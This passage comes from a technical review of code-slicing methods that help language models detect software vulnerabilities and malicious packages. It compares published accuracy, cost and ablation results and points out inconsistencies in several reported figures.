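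On PrimeVul, by contrast, LLMxCPG's errors were all missed flaws. It flagged 18 of the 40 flawed functions and none of the 40 clean ones. Its F1 is lower than if it had flagged every function, but a reviewer would much rather have 18 correct reports than 80 reports of which half are wrong. However, 40 clean functions are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 7% of clean functions would flag none of 40 about one time in twenty, and it would raise nearly 700 false alarms on 9,900 clean functions.

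Pinzger and colleagues used a stricter test on PrimeVul. They gave agents pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired, and counted a pair only if the agent judged both correctly. Their best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 42.0% of 200 pairs, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier system they cite. LLMxCPG's 18 out of 40, or 45%, isn't comparable with these results because its sample contained only the kinds of flaw it had trained to find. Also, at most 30 of the 40 flawed functions can have had their repaired version in the sample, because the numbers of flawed and clean functions differed within some kinds of flaw. For double frees, there were 8 flawed functions and 15 clean ones.

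The contrast between SVEN and PrimeVul may come partly from the threshold. Lekssays and colleagues set γ separately for each of the four main test sets, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on 20 labelled examples:

| Test set | Threshold γ |
|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 0.594 |
| FormAI | 0.547 |
| SVEN | 0.334 |
| ReposVul | 0.193 |

On ReposVul, the system therefore called a slice vulnerable even when the model's estimated probability was only 20%. The researchers suggest that users label about 20 examples from their own code to set the threshold. This is hard for someone who doesn't yet know where any of the flaws are. Accuracy measured on 20 examples is also uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so the threshold that works best on them may not work best on the rest of the code. And if half the examples are flawed, the threshold will be too low for a codebase in which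 flaws are rare.

The ReposVul figures are also inconsistent. With 60 flawed samples, a recall of 0.700 means 42 correct reports, and a precision of 0.542 means about 35 false alarms. That leaves about 25 clean samples labeled correctly, for an accuracy of about 0.55, whereas the paper reports 0.634. The three figures would be consistent if about 41% of the samples were flawed, but then a detector that called every sample safe would have an accuracy of 0.59. In either case, LLMxCPG was only a little more accurate on these larger samples than a detector that always gives the same answer.

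The figures for the 2025 flaws also do not match the stated sample size of 57 flawed and 57 clean samples. They exactly fit 45 of each.

### The test without slicing

Lekssays and colleagues measured the contribution of slicing with an ablation. They gave the labelling model the full code in place of the slice, and accuracy fell on all three sets they tested:

| Test set | Accuracy on slices | Accuracy on full code |
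|---|---|---|
| FormAI | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| PrimeVul | 0.725 | 0.488 |
| SVEN | 0.602 | 0.508 |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of these drops. On PrimeVul and SVEN, the model did about as well on full code as a coin toss. The researchers report no such test on ReposVul, where the samples were longest and slicing removed the most code.

The comparison favours slices, however, because the labelling model had trained only on slices. Full code was unfamiliar input, with comments, unrelated statements and several times as many lines. A model that had trained on full functions might do just as badly on slices. The threshold may also have hurt the results on full code, as the researchers do not say whether they chose a new one for it.

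Unfamiliar input can easily make the labelling model less accurate. In another test, they replaced the names of function parameters in the slices with random ones, which doesn't change what the code does. On SVEN, recall fell from 0.953 to 0.698, and F1 fell to 0.614. If new names alone can make the model miss another quarter of the flaws, switching from slices to full code could lower its accuracy considerably even if slices had no advantage of their own.

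A fair test would train a second copy of the labelling model on the full code of the same samples and set its threshold the same way. If that copy scored 0.80 on FormAI, slicing would account for almost none of the drop from 0.815 to 0.676, and if it scored 0.68, slicing would account for almost all of it. Lekssays and colleagues did not train such a copy.

*Representation Matters* (Stoltman, Tang and Cai, 2026) avoids this problem by testing a model with no special training on either kind of input. The model was given 107 functions, mostly from PrimeVul's flawed and repaired pairs, and told which type of flaw to look for. It was right 53.5% of the time when it read source code and 83.2% of the time when it read a text version of each function's syntax tree and program dependence graph. Adding the source code to the graph text often made the results worse.

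This suggests that the form of the input can make a large difference even without training. But the graph text covered the whole function and listed its dependences explicitly, so the experiment did not test whether removing lines helps. The 83.2% was also the best result from ten kinds of input tested on the same 107 functions. The six kinds that used only graph text averaged 74.4%.

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result for slicing. They trained a detector on their own data using the LLMxCPG method and compared it with VulnLLM-R, a seven-billion-parameter model that reads the full code of each sample and reasons before it answers. The LLMxCPG detector did much worse. They thought this was partly because its slices may leave out critical code and partly because it answers in a single word.

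Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. A version of VulnLLM-R trained to answer without reasoning also did worse than the full version, so reasoning probably accounts for some of the gap. Lekssays and colleagues had tried to teach their own labelling model to reason, using examples from DeepSeek-v3, but its accuracy stayed about the same. They suspected they had too few good examples.

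### Fifty queries checked by experts

LLMxCPG's errors can come from either of its models. To find out which, three security experts examined 50 queries from the PrimeVul and SVEN tests, half from cases where the system's final label was correct and half from cases where it was wrong. They judged whether each query matched the flaw and captured the code needed to understand it.

For the 25 wrong labels, they found:

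| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The query looked for a different kind of flaw | 10 |
| The query looked for the right kind of flaw but missed essential code | 8 |
| The query was right, and the labelling model made the mistake | 7 |

In 18 of the 25 cases, the labelling model received the wrong code or too little of it. Its instructions made this worse by describing the snippet as possibly incomplete but containing all the important context. The model also had no way to request more code or to answer that it couldn't tell.

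Of the 25 correct labels, 19 followed a correct query and 6 followed a wrong or incomplete one. With only two possible labels, the model will sometimes pick the right one without detecting the flaw, so some of the correct results in the main tests are probably due to chance.

The audit also gives a rough idea of what better queries would achieve. LLMxCPG labelled about 62% of the PrimeVul and SVEN samples correctly. If the 50 cases are typical, about 58% of its queries were correct, and it chose the right label about 81% of the time after a correct query and 35% of the time after a wrong one. Perfect queries would therefore raise accuracy from 62% to about 81%. A labelling model that made no mistakes after a correct query, but did no better after a wrong one, would raise it to about 73%. These estimates rest on only 25 cases of each kind and could be off by a good deal, but they suggest that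 LLMxCPG lost more accuracy by selecting the wrong code than by misreading the code it selected.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, found a similar pattern in other tools. They classified the causes of 5,896 false alarms from conventional analysers and language-model tools. In 3,734, the tool had misclassified a point in the program, such as a source or a sink. In another 861, it had cut off relevant code in other functions. The study excluded LLMxCPG because it would have needed local training and considerable adaptation.

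Lekssays and colleagues ran Joern's built-in vulnerability queries on the same 50 samples, and the queries found none of the flaws. These queries search for a fixed list of dangerous C functions, but developers often call such functions through their own wrappers. The query model can read a wrapper and write a query for it, which is the main reason to use a language model for this step.

### The query model's context window

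The query model has to read the code before it can write a query. Lekssays and colleagues trained it on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, or about 3,200 lines at ten tokens a line. Heelan's small ksmbd input would fit within this limit, but his large one would be three times too long. The labelling model reads only the slice, which is rarely too long, so the researchers could run it with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

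Slicing therefore helps the second model but not the first, the query model, which still has to find a few suspicious lines among thousands in the unsliced code. If it overlooks them or suspects the wrong kind of flaw, the slice will be built around something else.

The query model's input limit affected the researchers' own tests. They found 81 flaws from 2025 that were of the right types and had a public fix, but they had to leave out 24 (30%) because the files changed by the fix were too long for the model. The remaining 57 inputs were still much smaller than a codebase, because the researchers used the fix to decide which files to include. Someone looking for unknown flaws has no fix to go by and would need another way to divide the code into pieces.

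Joern can analyse far more code than the query model can read. In principle, the model could read one file and write a query that follows data through the rest of the project, but the query has to describe both a source and a sink, and the model may not be able to describe one that is in a file it hasn't read. For example, if a web request enters the program in one file and reaches a wrapper around a dangerous function in another, the model may need to read both files to write a query that links the request to the wrapper.

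A larger context window would help with this. The base model accepts 128,000 tokens, and the researchers kept to 32,000 only because they lacked the computing power to train on longer inputs. Even 128,000 tokens would hold only about 13,000 lines of code, roughly half of ksmbd.

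## Trace Gadgets, slices that follow one execution path

Trace Gadgets, a format for Java web applications, gives the model a separate slice for each execution path to a suspicious point, whereas LLMxCPG's slices can mix several paths to the same point. Both build on the "code gadgets" that Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) used in *VulDeePecker* to train what they describe as the first deep-learning vulnerability detector.

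### Code gadgets and their list of calls

VulDeePecker looks for buffer errors and mismanaged resources in C and C++ programs, starting from calls to library functions such as `strcpy`, which copies a string into a buffer without checking that it fits. A slicer collects the statements that can affect each argument of the call, and VulDeePecker joins these slices into one gadget. In the paper's example, the slice on the buffer has three lines and the slice on the string has six. Both include the `strcpy` call, so the gadget has eight lines.

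The slicer follows only data dependences, so it leaves out any `if` that checks the string's length before the copy. A safe copy can therefore produce the same gadget as a dangerous one. The researchers deleted gadgets that appeared with both labels, which probably removed some of the hardest cases from their test. They also limited their neural network's input to 50 tokens per gadget, although the average gadget had 100. For calls like `strcpy`, this cut off the beginning of longer gadgets, where untrusted data often enters.

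They first sliced from 6,045 library functions, then from only the 140 that a commercial scanner links to these flaws. Recall rose from 83.9% to 93.9%, but the higher figure counts only flaws at those 140 functions. The short list leaves out 17% of the flawed gadgets in the full collection. If the test data had the same mix, the detector found about 78% of all flawed gadgets with the short list, down from 83.9% with the long one. *SySeVR* (2018), from the same group, lists the restriction to library calls and the reliance on data dependence among VulDeePecker's weaknesses.

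### One gadget for each path

Mächtle, Loose and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Gadgets*, look for injection flaws, in which untrusted data reaches a sink unchecked. Their own example is a handler for web requests that does roughly this:

```
handle(request):
    if request has a parameter A:
        p = parameter A
    else:
        p = "DEFAULT"
    write a log message
    run p as a database command     # sink
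```

A backward slice from the last line drops only the log message. It keeps both assignments to `p`, and the model has to work out that one is dangerous and the other harmless. Trace Gadgets splits the handler in two:

```
gadget 1:
    if request has a parameter A:
        p = parameter A
    run p as a database command

gadget 2:
    if request has no parameter A:
        p = "DEFAULT"
    run p as a database command
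```

In gadget 1, a visitor can run any database command. In gadget 2, the command never changes.

The tool produces gadgets in five steps:

1. It finds the handlers, which are the methods that take a web request as a parameter.
2. It keeps only the methods that lie between a handler and a sink. The list of sinks comes from FindSecBugs, a free scanner for Java.
3. An emulator steps through these methods without running the application. Wherever an `if` has an `else`, it splits into two copies, one for each branch. It records everything on a path as a single method, even if the code came from several classes.
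4. A slicer removes the statements on each path that cannot affect the sink.
5. An optimiser simplifies the result, and a decompiler turns it back into Java with uniform names and style.

The tool reads compiled bytecode, so it also works on applications whose source code is secret.

The number of paths can grow quickly, because each `if`–`else` statement in a row doubles it. A handler with ten has 2^10, or 1,024, paths. Mächtle and colleagues found that many conditions in web applications have no `else` and often just enforce a limit. The emulator keeps such an `if` whole instead of splitting, so if seven of the ten had no `else`, it would produce only 2^3, or 8, gadgets. A gadget can therefore cover more than one path. Step 2 also helps, because it keeps the emulator out of methods unrelated to the sink. Without that step, only 55% of traces succeeded.

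With both measures, the tool produced gadgets for 89.4% of 1,000 handlers from real applications, in a median time of 11 seconds. Another 5.4% reached the five-minute limit. Most of the other failures came from Java's `throw` instruction, which the emulator cannot handle. This matters for security because Java code often rejects bad input by throwing an exception.

### Accuracy on longer inputs

Mächtle and colleagues wanted short inputs because they expected models to understand code less well as the input grew. To test this, they used CRUXEval, in which a model reads a short function and predicts its output for a given input. They surrounded the function with unrelated CRUXEval functions, in random order and with random names. Each model worked on 100 functions as the prompt grew past 32,000 tokens.

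Phi-4, a small open model, was the most accurate of the seven models on short prompts, with more than 70% of its answers correct. On long prompts, its accuracy fell to about 10%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost as accurate as on short prompts.

This task is easier than a security review because the prompt named the relevant function, and that function did not interact with any of the others. GPT-4o's steady score is therefore compatible with the drop that Heelan saw in o3, which had to find the flaw as well as understand it. The code's position in the input also affects accuracy. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025) tested ten models and found that the strongest could repeat code from anywhere in a long input almost perfectly, but understood it less well when it was near the middle. On CRUXEval, the paper reports a median accuracy drop of 53% as the relevant code approached the middle.

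Newer models handle long inputs better in general. The research group Epoch AI found that the input length at which the best models reach 80% accuracy on two long-context benchmarks grew more than 250-fold in nine months.

Shorter input probably explains little of the improvement from Trace Gadgets, however. Mächtle and colleagues compared input sizes on Juliet, a collection of small artificial programs. The median was 178 tokens for a whole function, 165 for a code gadget and 118 for a trace gadget, which is 34% shorter than the function and 28% shorter than the code gadget. Every model in the length experiment could easily process 178 tokens, so a gain on inputs this short would have to come mainly from which code the gadgets keep and how they arrange it.

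### Fewer false alarms, and more missed flaws

For the main test, the researchers used the SQL injection cases in the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java web handlers. They had not used this set to train or tune any of their own models. A detector flags a handler if it judges any of the handler's gadgets to be vulnerable.

| Detector | Input | Flawed handlers flagged | Clean handlers flagged | F1 |
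|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | code gadgets | 96% | 93% | ≈ 0.70 |
| VulDeePecker | trace gadgets | 84% | 68% | ≈ 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | functions or code gadgets | 100% | 100% | ≈ 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | trace gadgets | 95% | 62% | 0.77 |
| CodeT5+ | trace gadgets | 100% | 73% | 0.76 |
| Semgrep | source code | 86% | 60% | 0.74 |
| CodeQL | source code | 100% | 89% | ≈ 0.73 |

The scores marked ≈ are arithmetic from the other two columns, using the share of flawed handlers that the published scores imply, about 54%.

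Mächtle and colleagues report that trace gadgets cut false positive rates by 29% for VulDeePecker (27% if calculated from the rounded rates) and 38% for GPT-4o. However, VulDeePecker also missed four times as many flaws, and its F1 remained at the level it would get by flagging every handler. The improvement in GPT-4o is more convincing. It flagged everything when given functions or code gadgets, so its answers did not distinguish safe handlers from flawed ones. With trace gadgets, it cleared 38% of the safe handlers and missed only 5% of the flawed ones.

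These comparisons avoid the main problem with LLMxCPG's ablation, in which a model trained on slices had to read full code. The researchers trained VulDeePecker separately on each kind of input and gave GPT-4o no special training on any of them. But trace gadgets differ from code gadgets in several ways, including split paths, merged methods and uniform style, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences helped.

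The researchers suspect that part of the gain comes from the benchmark itself. Many of its handlers contain an apparent flaw that no request can reach because the data flow is broken. Trace gadgets leave out these dead routes, whereas a model that reads the whole function has to detect them. The advantage would be smaller on code with fewer dead routes.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of "at least 4%" over scanners such as CodeQL. That figure is GPT-4o's margin over Semgrep, the scanner the researchers rated best, and amounts to three F1 points. CodeQL raised more false alarms than GPT-4o but missed nothing.

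None of these detectors is precise enough to use alone, since each flags at least 60% of clean handlers. Splitting handlers into paths adds to the false alarms, because every extra gadget is another chance for a mistake. If a model wrongly flags 20% of harmless gadgets, and its mistakes are independent, it flags 59% of clean handlers with four gadgets, which is close to the benchmark's average of 3.7 gadgets per handler.

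Newer models have scored much higher on the same benchmark, though on a different task. In *ZeroFalse* (2025), Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored an F1 of about 0.91 when judging CodeQL's warnings. Testing each report is another way to deal with false alarms. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a Java tool that also follows a path from an entry point to a sink, but gives the model the complete methods along it. The model then writes an input meant to trigger the flaw, and running the program on that input can confirm the report.

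Mächtle and colleagues also scanned applications from popular packages on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-to-run software, using CodeT5+, a small code model they had trained on gadgets. They found two previously unknown flaws. In Bamboo, a server that builds and tests software, an attacker could store a script that later ran in another user's browser, and the researchers used this to create an administrator account. In GeoServer, which publishes maps and other geographic data, an attacker could make the server send requests of their choosing. An independent researcher reported the GeoServer flaw at about the same time. According to MITRE's *CVE-2024-29198* (2025), the flaw was in a page for demonstration requests, and the repaired versions remove the component responsible. These finds show that the method works outside benchmarks, but the researchers do not say how many false alarms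 they had to check to find the two flaws.

### FocusVul learns where to slice

Trace Gadgets relies on a hand-written list of sinks. In *Learning to Focus*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to choose where slices start. Their system, FocusVul, works on one C or C++ function at a time.

Zheng and colleagues trained a small model to predict which lines of a function are relevant, using 6,443 pairs of flawed and repaired functions from PrimeVul. They labelled a line as relevant if the repair had changed it. The model reads a function in overlapping segments of up to 512 tokens and scores each line using its text, the lines around it and a summary of the whole function. To keep the model from memorising that lines with `free()` or `NULL` tend to be relevant, they hid 30% of the tokens in changed lines and 10% in other lines.

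New code has no repair yet, so the model predicts which lines a repair would change. Joern computes backward and forward slices from those lines, and FocusVul adds neighbouring blocks of code to preserve the order of execution. A second model reads the result and labels the function.

Repairs don't always show where a flaw lies. A repair that only inserts a missing check changes no line of the flawed version, so there is no line in that version to label. Pinzger and colleagues found many such repairs in PrimeVul.

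Zheng and colleagues trained four labelling models on each kind of input and tested them on PrimeVul functions, among which flaws are rare:

| Labelling model | F1, whole functions | F1, rule-based slices | F1, FocusVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| CodeT5 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Slices built from fixed rules, such as starting at sensitive calls, were only a little better than whole functions. FocusVul at least doubled the score of every model, with an average gain of 164% over whole functions. With CodeT5, FocusVul found 35% of the flaws, and 52% of its reports were correct. VulDeePecker found 66% of the flaws on the same test, but fewer than 3% of its reports were correct.

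One variant used the real changed lines during training and a set of fixed rules during testing. All four models did worse with it than with whole functions. This supports the suspicion that LLMxCPG's labelling model did badly on full code partly because it hadn't been trained on full code.

FocusVul removed only 19% of the tokens in the test functions, which seems too little to double a score. Some of the gain may come from losing less relevant code when long functions are cut off. When the researchers measured this with a 512-token limit, whole functions kept 62% of the relevant tokens and FocusVul's selections kept 73%. The selection may also give the labelling model a hint. If the first model finds suspicious lines mostly in flawed functions, the labelling model can learn to recognise inputs built around such lines. Marking the predicted lines in the full function would show how much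 of the gain comes from this hint, but Zheng and colleagues did not try it.

FocusVul no longer outperforms general models. Its best version classified both functions correctly in 28% of 435 pairs, each made up of a flawed function and its repaired version. The Claude Opus 5.5 agent in Pinzger and colleagues' study, which was not trained on slices, did so in 42% of the study's own sample of PrimeVul pairs.

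### When there is no valid slice

A reviewer that uses slicing needs a rule for code it cannot slice. If FocusVul's first model selects no lines, the system uses fixed rules to start the slice from features such as sensitive calls. Joern could not parse 9.84% of the functions, so FocusVul passes those whole to the labelling model. DeepWukong, an older detector in the same comparison, labels a function vulnerable if it can't extract a slice. This avoids missing flaws in those functions, but where flaws are rare, almost every such label is a false alarm.

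Mächtle and colleagues describe no fallback for the roughly one in ten real handlers for which their tool produced no gadget. Unless a reviewer reads those handlers in full, the review will miss any flaws in them.

### Flaws outside both methods

Trace Gadgets can find only flaws that end at a sink on the FindSecBugs list. The researchers believe the format would also suit other languages and other source-to-sink flaws, but it would still not cover missing permission checks. It also cannot capture race conditions, because the emulator does not reproduce the timing between threads.

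FocusVul learns which code is relevant from past fixes to C and C++ code, not from a fixed list of flaw types, so it is likely to miss flaws unlike those in its training data. It also analyzes only a single function, so it cannot determine whether a caller has already checked the input. Trace Gadgets can include that check if it lies on the execution path.

Both methods also learn from flaws that programmers introduced by accident. Mächtle and colleagues warn that theirs does not protect against deliberately planted flaws, as in a supply-chain attack, because an attacker can write code to mislead the model.

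## Scanning software packages for malicious code

Programmers install packages (bundles of reusable code) from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Attackers publish packages that steal passwords or run other malware. They also break into developers' accounts to add malicious code to packages that people already trust. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei et al., 2026) reports that GitHub published 7,197 advisories about malicious packages in 2025, 69% more than in 2024.

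Detecting malicious code requires judging what the code is for. If a program reads saved passwords and contacts a server, the model has to judge whether there is a legitimate reason to do both. Finding accidental flaws involves different questions, such as whether a length check is correct, so results on malicious code don't transfer directly. But this research includes a large experiment that tested the same model on both slices and whole files. The model had no special training on either input, so training gave neither an advantage, unlike in LLMxCPG's ablation.

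### From a sensitive call to a slice

The experiment comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALTOTAL*. Their system, MalTotal, scans Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and PHP in four steps:

1. It searches the code for sensitive calls, which run commands, use the network, handle files, read private data or encrypt. The list has 2,147 functions built into the five languages. A language model extends it by reading each outside library function that the project uses and deciding whether that function is sensitive too.
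2. Joern builds a code property graph, and a slicer works backward from each sensitive call. It follows data dependences, control dependences and function calls, up to a call depth of three.
3. MalTotal drops any slice that lies entirely inside another and merges slices that overlap enough.
4. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, reads the merged slices and judges whether they are malicious. Its prompt contains a few worked examples.

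The researchers' own example is a Python script that steals cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to websites. It does roughly this:

```
 4     webhook = the attacker's web address
 6-15  def cookieLogger():
           read the cookies that each browser has saved
17     cookies = cookieLogger()
19-22  if (a condition):
           ...
       else:
           requests.post(webhook, ...)     # sends data out
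24     info = requests.get(...)            # looks up the user
25     requests.post(webhook, ...)         # sends data out
```

The cookie reader and both `requests.post` calls count as sensitive. The slice from the cookie reader lies inside the slices from the two `post` calls, so MalTotal drops it. It then divides the number of lines the other two slices share by the number of lines that appear in at least one of them, and merges the slices if the result is above 0.3. If both slices contain lines 4, 6–15 and 17, they share 12 of 18 lines (0.67), so the model receives the code that steals the cookies and the code that sends them in one slice. Two slices that share only an import line stay separate.

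To extend the list of sensitive calls, the language model examined 27,746 library functions and marked 694 as sensitive. Zhao and colleagues checked 347 of these by hand and found four mistakes. They report no check of the 27,052 functions the model left off the list. If any of those were sensitive, no slice would start at calls to them.

### Slices cut by hand

Before building MalTotal, Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot on 250 malicious samples, 50 in each of five languages. They gave DeepSeek-V3 every sample in three forms: the whole repository, a concatenation of all files containing sensitive calls, and a slice they had cut by hand.

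| Input | Too long for the model | Missed, as published | Missed, counted from the results for each language | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole repository | 25.2% | 4.1% | 9 of 187 | 39.7 million |
| Files with sensitive calls | 9.6% | 3.4% | 9 of 226 | 8.2 million |
| Slice cut by hand | 0% | 0.5% | 1 of 250 | 0.9 million |

The published rates exclude samples that were too long for the context window, and they differ slightly from the rates implied by the per-language results (4.8%, 4.0% and 0.4%). If the overlong samples count as missed, the gap is much wider, and the model misses 72 of the 250 samples (29%) as whole repositories and 33 (13%) as files. Most of the advantage of slices in the pilot therefore came from fitting into the context window. Current windows hold 200,000 to a million tokens, according to Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, so newer models would skip fewer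 repositories.

The remaining advantage was mostly in JavaScript, which accounted for seven of the nine misses on whole repositories and seven of the nine on files. In the other four languages, the model missed only two of the 144 repositories it could read.

These slices are the best a slicer could produce, because the researchers knew where the malicious code was, kept all of it and removed the rest. The pilot also contained no harmless code, so a model that called everything malicious would have missed nothing.

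### Automatic slices against whole files

In the main test, MalTotal generated its own slices, and the data included harmless packages and repositories. In the ablation, Zhao and colleagues removed the slicer and gave DeepSeek-V3 the full text of each file that contained a sensitive call, one file at a time.

| Language | Malicious samples | Precision, files | Precision, slices | Recall, files | Recall, slices |
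|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3,188 | 96.6% | 95.7% | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| JavaScript | 3,438 | 93.1% | 93.3% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| Go | 80 | 95.8% | 95.9% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Java | 75 | 95.5% | 97.1% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| PHP | 143 | 98.4% | 98.5% | 88.1% | 90.2% |

Recall was 2.0 to 5.7 percentage points higher with slices than with whole files, while precision changed little. In Python, slices let the model catch about 180 more malicious packages and cut the share it missed from 8.8% to 3.1%. In JavaScript, it caught about 70 more. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. In Go, Java and PHP, the gains were two or three samples each, too few to mean much on their own.

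Shorter input may not fully explain the improvement. MalTotal's slices can combine code from several files, whereas the model read whole files separately. If one file collected passwords and another sent them away, only the slice would show both. Zhao and colleagues' ablation did not include a version that gave the model all the files contributing to a slice, in full and together. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from removing code.

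Removing the library functions that the language model had added to the list of starting points lowered recall by 1.3 to 2.5 points. In JavaScript the loss was 2.4 points, slightly more than from removing the slicer.

Automatic slices also did worse than hand-cut ones. MalTotal missed 3% to 13% of malicious samples, depending on the language, compared with 1 of 250 in the pilot. The samples differ, but both used the same model, so a gap this large suggests that many of MalTotal's misses come from how it selects code.

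The small change in precision matters more for a registry because most of its packages are harmless. On the Python packages, the published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 4.3% of harmless packages with slices and 3.1% with whole files. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) estimates that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, about 24% of reports would be correct with slices and 28% with whole files. Both would be too imprecise to block packages automatically. GitHub, which runs npm, scans every new version of every package, and one of its engineers wrote in April 2026 that even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day, according to OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning*.

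### How much code to keep

Zhao and colleagues used 500 samples to test how MalTotal should build its slices. They began with call depth:

| Call depth | Recall | F1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.910 | 7,444 |
| 2 | 0.902 | 0.921 | 9,183 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.942 | 9,613 |
| 4 | 0.917 | 0.934 | 10,227 |
| 5 | 0.901 | 0.920 | 11,158 |

F1 peaked at a depth of three. The researchers attribute this to shallower slices leaving out behaviour spread over several functions, and deeper ones adding harmless code that distracts the model. However, the recall figures are consistent with a set of only about 133 malicious samples. If so, a depth of three caught five more than a depth of one and two more than a depth of four. Going from three to five also added only 16% more tokens, which is little extra code to distract the model. The results support following calls for a few steps,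 but they can't show that three is better than two or four.

The next test kept the depth at three and changed what went into the slice. MalTotal normally uses the dependences to choose functions and gives the model the whole of each one. One variant gave the model only the lines on the slice. Other variants kept whole functions but left out a kind of connection.

| What the model read | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average tokens |
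|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole functions, all connections | 0.952 | 0.932 | 0.942 | 9,613 |
| Whole functions, no control dependences | 0.945 | 0.909 | 0.927 | 9,423 |
| Whole functions, no data dependences | 0.943 | 0.865 | 0.902 | 8,395 |
| Whole functions, no call chains | 0.927 | 0.864 | 0.894 | 4,747 |
| Sliced lines only, all connections | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.865 | 4,032 |

Bare lines gave the worst result. They used less than half as many tokens as whole functions, but the model caught about 11 fewer malicious samples and its false alarms rose from 6 to about 14. Zhao and colleagues think the model needs the code around the slice, such as variable set-up, loop conditions and programmers' comments, to work out what a function is for.

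This seems to contradict the pilot, in which minimal excerpts did best, but a person who cuts an excerpt by hand can check that it still makes sense and restore any line the reader needs. A slicer keeps only the lines for which the graph records a dependence, so it drops comments that explain a function's purpose. The smallest input that contains the malicious operations can therefore be too small for the model to judge them. In these tests, slicing worked best for choosing functions, which the model then read in full. Heelan and noperator also gave their models whole functions from ksmbd.

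Leaving out call chains lowered F1 more than leaving out either kind of dependence. Call chains may help more in reviewing malicious code than other code, because malicious code often collects data in one function and sends it out in another. In some tests on accidental flaws, adding callers and callees did not help.

Some of these differences are probably noise. Another variant, which followed only call chains, had a recall of 0.887, and adding control dependences lowered recall to 0.865, or about three more missed samples. The gap between whole functions and bare lines is larger and appears in both precision and recall, so it is the best-supported result of the design tests.

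### Cost and missed cases

Slices were much cheaper to review. Zhao and colleagues compared the cost of three inputs on 2,168 GitHub repositories:

| Input | Tokens | Cost | Time per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| All source files | 319 million | $86.25 | 252 s |
| Files with sensitive calls | 118 million | $31.87 | 124 s |
| Slices | 19 million | $5.19 | 140 s |

MalTotal used 94% fewer tokens than a review of every file. Part of that saving came from a simple search for sensitive calls, which ruled out most of the files. Slicing used 84% fewer tokens than reviewing the remaining files in full. But building the graph and cutting the slices took slightly longer than having the model read the extra code, so slicing did not save time.

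The researchers then spent $338 scanning 120,000 repositories, which they chose because their popularity looked artificial. MalTotal flagged 1,553. On manual review, 564 were malicious and previously unknown, 502 were false alarms, and 487 were openly labeled as security research or malware collections. Only 36% of the flagged repositories were new malicious ones, although precision on the test sets had been above 93%. Nobody reviewed the repositories that MalTotal did not flag, so its recall in this scan is unknown.

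Zhao and colleagues describe two kinds of malicious package that MalTotal missed in the main test. The first kind contains only harmless code but installs another package that is malicious. The second keeps its harmful logic in a separate script. One sample started PowerShell, a Windows tool for running scripts, to run a file containing the attack. The slicer started at the right call, but the slice ended there because the script was in another language. The model therefore received only the code that started the script, and many legitimate programs contain similar code. A stricter prompt might catch such cases, but it would also flag more legitimate programs.

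Reading whole source files would not have helped with either case. A reviewer would have to open the script or the other package.

### Slices against chunks in npm packages

In *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) report a larger gain from slicing, but against a weaker alternative. They used DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small code model, without training it for the task. Their slicer follows data from a source, such as a computer's stored settings, to a sink, such as a command or a network request. The alternative splits each package into chunks of 500 tokens. The model scores each slice or chunk from 0 to 1, and the system flags a package if any score reaches 0.8.

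| Input | Average tokens per package | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 500 tokens | 162,920 | 75.41% |
| Slices that follow only the order of execution | 379 | 75.65% |
| Slices that follow data from source to sink | 403 | 87.04% |

Chunking is a poor substitute for whole files. Cutting code every 500 tokens can separate the line that reads a password from the line that sends it, so the model never sees the two together. False alarms also add up, as with trace gadgets. An average package in this set makes about 326 chunks, so if the model independently misjudged 1% of harmless chunks, it would flag 96% of harmless packages of that size. The median package had 3,594 tokens and would have fit whole into the model's 16,000-token window, but the researchers did not test whole packages. A small model may also depend more on careful code selection than a large one.

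The two kinds of slice were about equally short, but only the slices that followed data improved accuracy over chunks. Cutting the input by more than 99% did almost nothing for accuracy by itself, so the improvement came from which lines the slicer kept.

The exact size of that improvement is uncertain. The paper's main table gives the data-following slices a precision of 96.23% and a recall of 72.90%, but other passages give 96.23% as the recall. For the 1,453 malicious and 1,084 harmless packages in the test, the first version implies an accuracy of about 83% and the second about 77%, and neither matches the reported 87.04%. Either way, data-following slices beat chunks by at least 13 points.

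The test also left out every package for which the slicer produced nothing, 44% of the malicious packages and 67% of the harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy would be lower on the full collection. If a registry treated packages without slices as safe, the system would catch between 41% and 54% of the malicious packages, depending on which recall figure is right. Nguyen and colleagues recommend running packages without slices in an isolated environment, or decoding their hidden code and slicing them again.

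### Newer models and hidden code

Many of the empty slices came from obfuscation, which means rewriting code to hide what it does. An attacker can store a program as a long list of numbers and decode it only when the package runs, so a slicer that reads the source finds no call to start from. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe an npm package, ai-sdk-ollama, in which attackers hid their code in a list of more than 1.3 million numbers, which made the file far too large for many models to read.

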